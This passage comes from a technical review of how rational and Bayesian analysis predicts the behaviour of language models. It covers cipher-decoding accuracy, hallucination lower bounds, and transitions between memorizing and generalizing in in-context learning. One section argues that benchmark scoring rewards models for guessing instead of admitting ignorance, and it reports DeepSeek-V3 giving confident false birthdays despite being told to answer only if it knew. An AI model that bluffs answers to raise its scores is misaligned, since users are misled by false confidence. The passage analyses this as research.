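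He was right about that, but the commenter's objection matters more for forecasting. If lists of factors make up one token in a billion, learning to factor would lower the average loss by only about two billionths of a nat, so a network may never learn to do it. A forecaster who knows that the optimal predictor could factor any number still doesn't know which abilities a trained network will have.

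### The teleological approach

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the 2024 journal version of their preprint, McCoy, Yao and colleagues adapted Anderson's rational analysis to language models. They call the method the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal. Anderson had used three factors to describe the problem a mind solves, and each has a counterpart in machine learning.

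| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in a trained network | For a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training task | Predicting the next word |
| Environment | Training distribution | Internet text |
| Computational limits | Architecture | A transformer |

McCoy and colleagues use this description to generate hypotheses and do not expect it to explain everything about a model. They are most interested in cases where people use a model for something other than its original task. Similarly, humans are prone to back pain because they walk upright in bodies inherited from mammals that walked on four legs, and the pain would be puzzling to anyone who considered only upright walking. A language model that decodes a cipher is a text predictor doing another job, and it may still show traces of the original one. These traces are the "embers of autoregression" in the paper's title, where autoregression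 means predicting each word from the words before it.

Researchers more often test language models with exams and psychological experiments designed for people. Someone who tested cipher decoding this way would probably not vary how ordinary the hidden message is, because that has no bearing on the cipher's rules, but an analysis of the training objective suggests doing so. Ku and colleagues present the work as an example of analysis at Marr's computational level.

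The three factors leave out how much training the network receives. This matters because the main prediction depends on the network having learned some things imperfectly.

### Where the prediction comes from

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The version with a shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers and puzzle hints. To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

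P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The prior, P(output), is the probability of the decoded message as a piece of text. The likelihood, P(input | output), is the probability of the coded letters if that message is correct. When several outputs could have produced the same input, the prior favors the more common ones.

But only one message fits a given string of rot-13. Its likelihood is one and every other message's is zero, so no prior can change the answer. A loss-optimal predictor of correctly decoded messages would therefore be just as accurate on strange sentences as on ordinary ones. To predict that language models will do worse on strange sentences, one must also assume that their learned likelihoods are imprecise, so that some wrong messages get a likelihood above zero.

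In one of the paper's examples, the correct message is "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by one letter in rot-13 ("punagrq" for "chanted" and "punatrq" for "changed"). Suppose a model assigns the coded letters a probability 100 times as high under "chanted" as under "changed", when the true ratio is infinite. If "changed" is 1,000 times as common in such sentences, the odds favor "changed" by ten to one. The table shows how the probability of the correct word depends on both ratios.

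| Likelihood ratio for the correct word | Both words equally common | Correct word 10 times as rare | Correct word 1,000 times as rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 91% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last row describes the optimum, and there the columns do not differ. The effect comes from the objective combined with underfitting. (Real web text contains some wrongly decoded messages, so even the best predictor of web text would allow for a slip now and then, but this could hardly account for large failures.)

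McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this analysis:

- **Output probability.** Models are more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- **Task probability.** Models are more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex, because little practice leaves the likelihood noisy. In the table, a rarer task moves a model to a higher row.
- **Input probability.** Models are sometimes more accurate on likely inputs, but the effect is weaker. Networks usually generalize to new inputs of a familiar kind, so only tasks that require knowledge of a specific input should suffer.

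### Five models on eleven tasks

The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. The eleven tasks included decoding ciphers, reversing or sorting lists of words, counting, forming acronyms, multiplying, and recalling the birthdays of public figures. Most can be solved by a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. The models received plain requests and always output the most probable next token.

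McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by altering sentences from a news service. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is a likely sentence, and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is an unlikely one. They estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older language model. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
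|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Moving misplaced articles ("box the") | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

Output probability had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task across the five models. In one exception, Gemini 1.0 decoded none of the ciphers.

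The effect of task frequency was even larger for shift ciphers. McCoy and colleagues found that the most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts and less than 3% with each of the other 22. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. Claude 3 also did best at 13, but it handled some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method from the same kind of objective.

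Similar gaps appeared in other tasks. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did much better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. All five models sorted words more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times as rare on the web. Counting accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write more often than nearby numbers.

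As expected, the probability of the input mostly made little difference. It had a large effect on birthdays, where a model can't work out the answer from the name, so the person has to have appeared in its training data.

The models' errors are better evidence for the Bayesian explanation than their accuracies, since almost any theory would predict lower accuracy on unfamiliar material. When the correct message was an ordinary sentence with one word changed to an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the right answer. Given one message in a cipher with a shift of 10, GPT-4 replied with "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow. If a model can barely decode a cipher, its likelihood is nearly the same for every message, so its answer depends mostly on the prior, which favors famous quotations.

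McCoy and colleagues found in a spelling test that the models could reliably spell their tokens, which weakens the objection that these tasks are unfair because language models process tokens, not letters. A more serious limitation is that the researchers looked for tasks on which they expected the models to do badly. This is legitimate for comparing likely cases with unlikely ones, since the comparison needs errors, but the results don't show how often the probability of an answer matters in ordinary use.

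### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested it on some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on ciphers was 47% for the least likely messages and 92% for the most likely. It scored far higher than GPT-4, but the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers was at least as wide.

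The effect of task frequency was weaker. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare variants. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. Since scores this high could hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, o1 did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 only when the message was a less likely sentence.

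Bayes' rule would produce the same pattern. Raising the likelihood ratio in the table from 100 to 10,000 barely changes accuracy when both words are equally common, but raises it from 9% to 91% when the correct word is 1,000 times as rare as the other. The effects of task and answer should therefore depend on each other, and a model that has learned a task well should fail only on very unlikely answers.

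OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought but reported how many tokens they contained. The model used more tokens for unlikely answers in all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability. In three of the five tasks with common and rare variants, it used about as many tokens for both. In the other two, ciphers and acronyms, it used far more for the rare variant, though its accuracy was almost the same. Token counts can therefore show that a task is harder for the model even when its accuracy hardly changes.

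McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with the teleological approach, since OpenAI had optimized o1 for reasoning and probably also trained it on next-word prediction. But the approach would have been consistent with almost any result. Training in reasoning could have explained a complete loss of sensitivity to probability, and training in prediction could have explained no change. Predicting the result would require knowing how much each objective contributes, which is much like having to know the prior and the likelihood separately.

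All six models in these two papers date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The comparative claim could still hold for newer models, but ciphers and word lists that were difficult in 2023 may now produce too few errors to test it. A new test would need harder examples or token counts. A model that can write and run code can avoid the problem, because a program that shifts letters back works whatever the message. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it ran code.

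### How much the predictions owe to the objective

Jones and Love complained that rational models had few constraints other than the behavior they were meant to explain. The predictions in "Embers of Autoregression" do better than most of the models Jones and Love criticized, though not in every respect.

The 2023 preprint by McCoy and colleagues presented the predictions together with the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so readers cannot check that the predictions came first. The tests of Claude 3, Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 and o1 came after the predictions were public, but by then anyone who had read the GPT-4 results could have guessed how similar models would behave without a theory of why. The preprint also listed eight further embers, such as societal biases and quirks of memorization. It drew partly on earlier research for these, and where the effects were already known, the approach explained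 them after the fact.

McCoy and colleagues measured at least part of the environment, an advantage over Oaksford and Chater's rarity assumption. They counted how often each cipher shift appears in C4. In the Pile, another text collection, they counted mentions of the endings that people add to words beginning with a vowel in the word game Pig Latin, and found 68 of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". The models' accuracy at encoding broadly followed these counts. C4 and the Pile were substitutes for training data that the developers had not released. The researchers had no formula for turning a count into an accuracy, so they predicted the direction of each effect but not its size.

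The experiments are evidence that the models learned from the frequencies in text, but they cannot single out next-word prediction as the cause of the three effects. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. A network that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides might show all three. People also find likely sentences easier to process and do better on tasks they have practiced, although the researchers suspect that people depend less on probability than the models do.

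### A minimum rate of false statements

The language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates (July 3, June 15 and January 1) when asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, which is in autumn. It had been told to answer only if it knew. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a minimum rate for them that does not depend on the transformer architecture or on errors in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

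The proof uses the language model as a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements. Draw half of a test set from the training distribution and half at random from E. The model labels a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Let m be the proportion of the test set that it labels wrongly. Then the probability that the model generates a false statement is at least

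2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample happens to include only 800 of them. The model has learned those 800 birthdays, and for each of the other 200 people it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates.

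- There are 364,000 false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each date for an unknown person a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, and labels them all false.
- It therefore mislabels 20% of the valid half of the test set and none of the false half, so m is 10%.
- The model gives the 800 known birthdays a total probability of 80%, as the source does, so δ is zero.
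- |V|/|E| is 1,000/364,000, or 0.3%.

The bound is 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual rate of false statements is 19.9%, since one guess in 365 is right by luck.

A model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays it knows, but one statement in five from the same source concerns somebody else, and giving those statements zero probability makes the loss infinite. Even giving them 5% instead of 20% raises the loss by 0.14 nats per statement. More generally, suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the statements the model labels valid by a factor s, then rescale everything to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, so training should remove most of the miscalibration.

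This prediction also concerns models that fall short of the loss optimum. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that matched the training distribution exactly would make no false statements but would need a prohibitive amount of data. The argument assumes that training brings the model's overall confidence close to the optimum while leaving its knowledge incomplete. Both assumptions are plausible, because a simple adjustment is enough to correct overconfidence, while a model can learn a birthday that follows no pattern only by reading it.

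Nobody knows how many facts are missing from the training text, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this using the fraction of observations that occurred exactly once. If 2,000 of 10,000 statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further statements will concern people who have not appeared before. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model (one that has had only the first phase of training) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

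The theorem behind this example includes a correction for sample size. With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

r − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where r is the fraction of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For a calibrated model and birthdays, with r at 20%, this guarantees an error rate of about 8% when N is one million and 18% when N is 100 million. Below about 330,000 examples it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to r, so calibration does not force it to make many more errors than this.

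A model can make errors because it lacks the capacity for a task, as well as because it lacks facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came at the start of the sentence. It is therefore wrong at least half the time on an equal mix of the two. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of thought, counts letters reliably.

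### Testing the bound

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 version on models they trained themselves, controlling how many facts appeared only once. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the article for the journal that published it in 2026.

Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, and facts about films. As predicted, false statements became more common as more of the facts appeared only once: their share rose from about 0% when no facts did to about 50% when all did. But when every fact appeared only once, a calibrated model should have made false statements almost all the time, so the bound could hold only because these models were badly miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns found that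 miscalibration also rose with the share of facts that appeared only once. They did not strictly check the bound, because the strength of the relationship varied widely between models and data sets.

They also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In one experiment with Google's T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%.

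The increase is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum. Miscalibration lowers that minimum but does not ensure that a model makes fewer errors. Someone who knows the training data and the objective can therefore use the theorem to rule out a calibrated model with very few false statements, but not to predict how many a given model will make.

The bound is less relevant to the chatbots people use than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is not calibrated in the sense the bound requires. Base models are often well calibrated, but later training with rewards can change this, as it did for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for a general audience, reported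 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less but that the problem remained hard to solve fully.

The theory also simplifies the environment by assuming that facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the text helps a model guess them, and that each fact is stated in only one way. The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration, not a count from any real model's training data. People already knew that language models make things up. The theory's new prediction was that they do this more often as the share of facts seen only once in training grows, and Miao and Kearns confirmed this only for small models and artificial training sets.

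Kalai and colleagues emphasize that the result applies to any method of fitting a distribution of text, not only to predicting one word at a time. They also argue that benchmark scoring, a quite different incentive, encourages the same behavior. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They propose including a confidence threshold in each question, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90% and a penalty of nine points, someone who is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, and so should abstain.

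This second argument shows which answers earn the highest score, but Kalai and colleagues did not test experimentally whether developers' use of such benchmarks makes their models guess more. Either pretraining or these benchmarks could lead a chatbot to give a false birthday. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates would be expected if it had spread its probability over many days, as the pretraining account implies. Its failure to abstain when told to answer only if it knew fits the test-score account. To separate the two, a developer could ask a model the same questions before and after the training that follows pretraining and compare how often it guesses.

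## Adding simplicity bias and limited training to the optimal prediction, 2023 to 2026

A forecaster who can calculate the loss-optimal behavior still has to judge how close training will bring a network to it, and how the network will behave during training. Researchers have studied this by training networks on tasks drawn from a larger family, where they can calculate the best predictions for the training tasks alone and for the whole family. Specializing in the training tasks gives the lowest training loss, but transformers often learn to handle the whole family first, and some have not specialized by the end of training.

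### General solutions with a higher loss

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on lists of worked examples to predict each output from the examples before it. Each list followed one linear rule, in which the output was a weighted sum of eight input numbers plus random noise. Before training, the researchers drew the weights for a fixed number of rules from a normal distribution, and every training list used one of these rules.

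A Bayesian who knows the training rules starts with a uniform prior over them. Later work calls this the memorizing predictor. A Bayesian who knows only the distribution the rules came from uses that distribution as the prior, which leads to ridge regression, a standard method. This is the generalizing predictor.

For example, suppose a rule has only one weight, the noise variance is 0.25, and the first example has input 1 and output 2. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. If there are only two training rules, with weights 0.5 and 2.5, the memorizing predictor assigns 2.5 about 55 times the probability of 0.5 and estimates the weight as 2.46.

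Networks trained on up to about 64 rules matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new rules. As the number of rules grew, the networks became more like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more training data per rule made a network more like the memorizing predictor. Above it, more data made the network more like ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor had a lower training loss.

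Underfitting might explain this if a network cannot store so many rules precisely. To test that, Raventós and colleagues blurred the rules stored in the memorizing predictor by the amount that worked best on new rules, and the networks still outperformed it. Training a smaller transformer four times as long also left its threshold unchanged, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and adding layers to the small transformer raised it, so the threshold depends on the learner as well as the data.

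A general solution can also disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after seeing eight labeled images. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label from the context or remember it from earlier training. They tested which it did using sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works.

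Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study of the same setup had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, while Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. Using more kinds of characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as they trained.

A preference for low loss can explain why models eventually memorize, but not why they learn the general solution first. Madhur Panwar and colleagues, who saw the same rise and fall of the general solution in regression, suggested that it comes first because it is simpler. But simplicity alone cannot explain why memorization later replaces it.

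### A weighted average of two predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) combines loss and simplicity in a model based on Anderson's rational analysis. The model treats training as Bayesian inference about which of two predictors to use. The prior favors the simpler predictor, and the training data are evidence for whichever fits them better. The network's predicted output is the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

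One of their tasks uses urns of colored balls. Each training sequence is drawn with replacement from one urn in a fixed collection. Suppose there are two colors and a sequence so far has 7 red balls and 1 blue. The generalizing predictor treats all mixtures of colors as equally likely in advance, so it gives the next ball a probability of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.80 of being red.

Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 50%. The 90% urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9⁷ × 0.1 = 0.048, and the 50% urn with probability 0.5⁸ = 0.0039. The posterior probability of the 90% urn is therefore 92%, and the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.87. On a new urn with 20% red balls, the generalizing predictor approaches 0.20 as the sequence gets longer, while the memorizing predictor approaches 0.50.

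Let N be the number of training steps. In the model, the log odds in favor of the memorizing predictor are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs that implement the memorizing and generalizing predictors.

An ideal Bayesian would gain the same amount of evidence from each training sequence, on average. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks learn less efficiently, because their loss usually falls as a power of the amount of training. The evidence therefore grows as N^(1−α) rather than N. The exponent β adjusts for the difference between a program's length and how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement, and γ sets the overall strength of the evidence.

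For illustration, let γΔL be 0.1, 1 − α be 0.5, and the complexity term be 20. (A network would learn a real memorizing predictor for two urns almost immediately, because the predictor would be so simple.) The last column applies the resulting weights to the sequence of 7 red balls and 1 blue.

| Training steps | Loss term | Log odds for memorizing | Weight on memorizing | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
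| 10,000 | 10 | −10 | less than 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 32,400 | 18 | −2 | 12% | 0.81 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 48,400 | 22 | 2 | 88% | 0.86 |
| 90,000 | 30 | 10 | more than 99.9% | 0.87 |

The crossover comes when the two terms are equal, at

N* = [complexity term / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding more urns makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its loss advantage, since a large collection of urns resembles the distribution it came from. If the complexity term doubles to 40, the crossover moves from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If the loss advantage also halves, the crossover moves to 640,000. The model therefore predicts that generalization lasts disproportionately longer as tasks become more diverse. If the advantage is close to zero, generalization could last for as long as anyone trains the network.

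### How well the model predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on small transformers trained on an urn task, linear regression or a classification task similar to the one with handwritten characters. For each version of a task and network, they did 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks. They fitted α, β and γ to the network's predictions at 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, then tested the model on the other 20%.

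They repeated this for 72 versions. On average, the model's predictions matched the networks' with an R² of 0.97 in regression, 92% agreement in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. An earlier method from Park and colleagues fits the weights separately at every combination, so it would need more than 900 parameters for many of these versions and cannot predict a combination it has not been fitted to.

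These figures are high partly because the two predictors can give similar answers. In the urn example, every possible weighting gives red a probability between 0.80 and 0.87. Predicting the weight itself is harder. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured where each network lay between the two predictors. They did not fit the model to this measure, but the measure correlated with the model's posterior probability at 0.98 or 0.99 in each task.

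The model also yielded some new predictions. As expected, networks moved toward memorization along an S-shaped curve and changed fastest near the predicted crossover. These successes add only a little support for the model, since it already matched the networks at most points.

To test the prediction about how long generalization lasts, Wurgaft and colleagues had to observe late crossovers, so they trained networks on 256 urns for two million steps and on 512 urns for ten million, compared with 100,000 steps in the main experiments. As the model predicted, the time to crossover grew faster than the number of urns. But the last two crossovers in the series came later than predicted, so the model was less accurate where it had to extrapolate furthest.

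This experiment also required gradually lowering the learning rate during training. With a constant rate, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors, although the model implies that they should eventually memorize. Lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted path. In regression, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its initial peak but not when it took 5,000, and the model doesn't explain the difference.

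### Whether the threshold is permanent

Raventós and colleagues had interpreted the threshold as a real change in what networks learn. With fewer rules, their small transformer approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The time of closest approach grew roughly as the number of rules to the power 0.47, so doubling the number of rules delayed it by about 39%. Above 1,024 rules, this pattern no longer held, and the transformer was still approaching ridge regression after two million steps.

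Wurgaft and colleagues object that a network can approach both predictors at once. Suppose its distance from ridge regression falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The network has moved closer to both, but faster toward the memorizing predictor. They found this pattern in regression networks trained on 256 and 512 rules. Those networks still generalized after 100,000 steps, but Wurgaft and colleagues think they would probably memorize eventually.

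Their evidence shows that continued progress toward ridge regression does not rule out later memorization, but it doesn't show that memorization would follow. The longer runs by Raventós and colleagues don't settle whether it would, either. If the time to crossover grows with the square of the number of tasks, four times as much training would only double the threshold, and a slightly steeper relationship would make the increase even harder to detect. Both accounts can give the same forecast for a network with a fixed training budget, but they differ about what would happen with further training.

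### How much the theorist can adjust

The model gives the theorist less freedom than most of the models Jones and Love criticized. Wurgaft and colleagues chose the training tasks, so they could calculate both predictors and the difference in loss. But they fitted three parameters to the networks they were explaining, and the best-fitting values depend on the network. For example, β falls as a transformer's feed-forward layers become wider, which means wider networks memorize more readily. To predict how a new architecture will behave, someone would first have to train some networks of that kind or rely on a trend found in other networks.

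A single complexity penalty may also be too crude. Singh and colleagues found that transformers with larger embeddings kept their in-context learning for longer, which seems to conflict with the idea that larger networks memorize more. But they widened a different part of the network, and they attributed the effect to less competition for space between the mechanisms for copying labels and memorizing them.

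Wurgaft and colleagues removed parameters from their model to test whether all three were necessary, and the fit got worse each time. Without α, the model predicted memorization much too early, and without β it penalized complexity far too heavily. They take this as support for the computational limits they assumed. It also means that these networks are a poor fit for the unadjusted theory, in which a learner uses all its evidence and each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability.

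The complexity estimates are another weak point. No procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it with file compression. They compressed the Python code for each predictor, along with any stored table of tasks, using four programs and took the size of the smallest file. This method counts the table of urns that a memorizing predictor needs, but an operation that is short in Python may still be hard for a transformer to learn.

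In three versions of the classification task, the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size, yet networks trained on few tasks strongly favored memorization. For these, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five, which gave a good fit. They disclosed the change, and it affected only three of the 72 versions, but critics of Bayesian models of the mind objected to this kind of after-the-fact adjustment.

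The model also requires a list of candidate predictors. An untrained network resembles neither of the two candidates, so Wurgaft and colleagues used a rule-of-thumb cutoff to exclude the start of training. Park and colleagues had found four strategies in transformers trained on another kind of sequence, and Wurgaft and colleagues expect that extending the model to all four strategies would be straightforward. The candidates for a language model trained on ordinary text are much less clear.

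Finally, the model covers only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to extend it to off-distribution inputs, where the two predictors can differ most. The same weights might not predict the network's behavior on a new urn. A network that behaves like a 50/50 average on familiar urns might behave differently on unfamiliar ones, for the same reason that networks with equal training loss can differ.

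### Other accounts of loss and complexity

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, arrived at a similar trade-off using a different measure of complexity. Their transformers ended up close to the memorizing predictor when trained on up to 128 rules, and close to ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. Those trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

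Carroll and colleagues explain this with a theorem about Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. After n observations, the log odds in favor of the memorizing solution are approximately

n × (its advantage in loss) − ln n × (its extra complexity).

Carroll and colleagues measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters that matter near a solution. A solution is simple if many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The coefficient describes the transformer itself, so it avoids the problem of comparing Python programs. But no one can calculate it for an ideal predictor that no network has learned. They also used it to explain the order of events, not to predict when they would happen.

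The measurements by Carroll and colleagues partly supported this explanation. The complexity of memorizing networks rose with the number of rules, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the number where networks began to approach ridge regression first. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising above 32 rules, perhaps because those networks had not fully learned the memorizing predictor. The theorem also implies that networks should always move from ridge regression to the memorizing predictor eventually, but networks with 362 or more rules stayed near ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues could not determine why, and they list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons.

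How long generalization lasts could in principle distinguish the two formulas. Suppose the memorizing solution's advantage is 0.001 nats per observation and its extra complexity is 10. Carroll and colleagues' formula then gives a crossover at about 117,000 observations. Doubling the extra complexity slightly more than doubles that number, to about 248,000, whereas doubling the complexity term in the urn illustration quadrupled the crossover time. This is not yet a fair test, because Carroll and colleagues don't claim that training steps correspond directly to observations in a Bayesian calculation.

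The reverse transition, known as grokking, is also hard to explain with either formula. Networks trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, can memorize their training examples first and learn a general method much later. If both solutions have the same training loss, a preference for simplicity should favor the general method from the start. Carroll and colleagues suggest that smaller terms omitted from their formula might account for grokking.

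Eric Elmoznino and colleagues, whose work Wurgaft and colleagues discuss, used data compression to argue that training a network to predict each item from the preceding ones favors solutions that are both accurate and simple. The total prediction loss over a sequence is the length of a code for that sequence, and a rule that takes many examples to learn makes the code longer because of the early errors. This is a reason to expect some preference for simplicity from the objective itself, but it does not predict when a transition will happen.

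Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, showed experimentally that such a preference can come from the training data. They trained transformers on an equal mixture of two kinds of random sequences. Each symbol depended only on the previous one in the simple kind, and on the previous three in the complex kind. A complex process can reproduce any simple one, so the transformers could have used the last three symbols every time. But when given a simple sequence, they predicted from the last symbol alone.

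Bayes' rule leads to the same choice. A complex process could produce many more patterns, so it gives any particular simple pattern a lower probability. With three possible symbols, the simple kind has 6 free probabilities and the complex kind has 54. In the approximation that Deora and colleagues use, each free probability lowers the log likelihood of a sequence of T symbols by (ln T)/2. After 300 symbols, the penalty for the complex kind is 137 nats larger. If the next symbol does depend on the previous three, the improvement in fit eventually outweighs this penalty.

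When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on complex sequences, the preference disappeared, and the networks used the longer history even for simple sequences. The preference was therefore part of the loss-optimal behavior for the mixture. Someone who had tested only the networks trained on the mixture could have mistaken it for an inductive bias.

They found a similar preference in GPT-4, using examples that fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". When the two rules disagreed on a new input, GPT-4 usually followed the simpler one. Its training data are private, so this result doesn't show whether the preference comes from a bias of the network or from a regularity in the text it learned from.

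### What "rational" adds

Raventós and colleagues called their networks non-Bayesian above the threshold because the networks did not use the training tasks as their prior. Wurgaft and colleagues call much the same behavior approximately Bayesian, assuming that the networks have a bias toward simplicity and use data inefficiently. They argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. But Wald's theorem implies that finding a prior that makes a behavior optimal does not by itself explain the behavior.

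Rational analysis contributes most here by supplying the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues derived them from the task, without fitting anything to the networks, and the networks moved between them. A forecaster who knew only that networks prefer simple solutions could not have calculated the 0.80 and 0.87 in the urn example. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the transition would not have helped, because the curve alone does not identify the predictors at either end.

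The timing of the transition depends much more on the fitted parameters. An ideal learner would use all its data, so α measures how far a network falls short of one. Describing the network as optimal given that shortfall does not explain the size of the shortfall. As in resource-rational analysis, the explanation would be more convincing if someone measured the limit separately.

A researcher should be able to estimate α, which is supposed to be the exponent in the network's loss curve, from the training loss alone and then use it to predict the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β declines regularly as width increases, so a researcher could fit that decline on narrow networks and use it to predict when wider ones will memorize.

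## Predicting networks trained by reward, 2019 to 2026

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a person or program scores the result, and training makes actions with a high score, called the reward, more likely. Some effects of learning to predict text remain after this training, as o1's continued sensitivity to probability showed.

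To predict what a network trained by reward will do, a forecaster could work out which policy, or set of probabilities for choosing actions, earns the most reward. But rewards give the network direct information only about the actions it tries, whereas a language model's training text contains the right next word even if the model would never have produced it.

### An action tried once in a million trials

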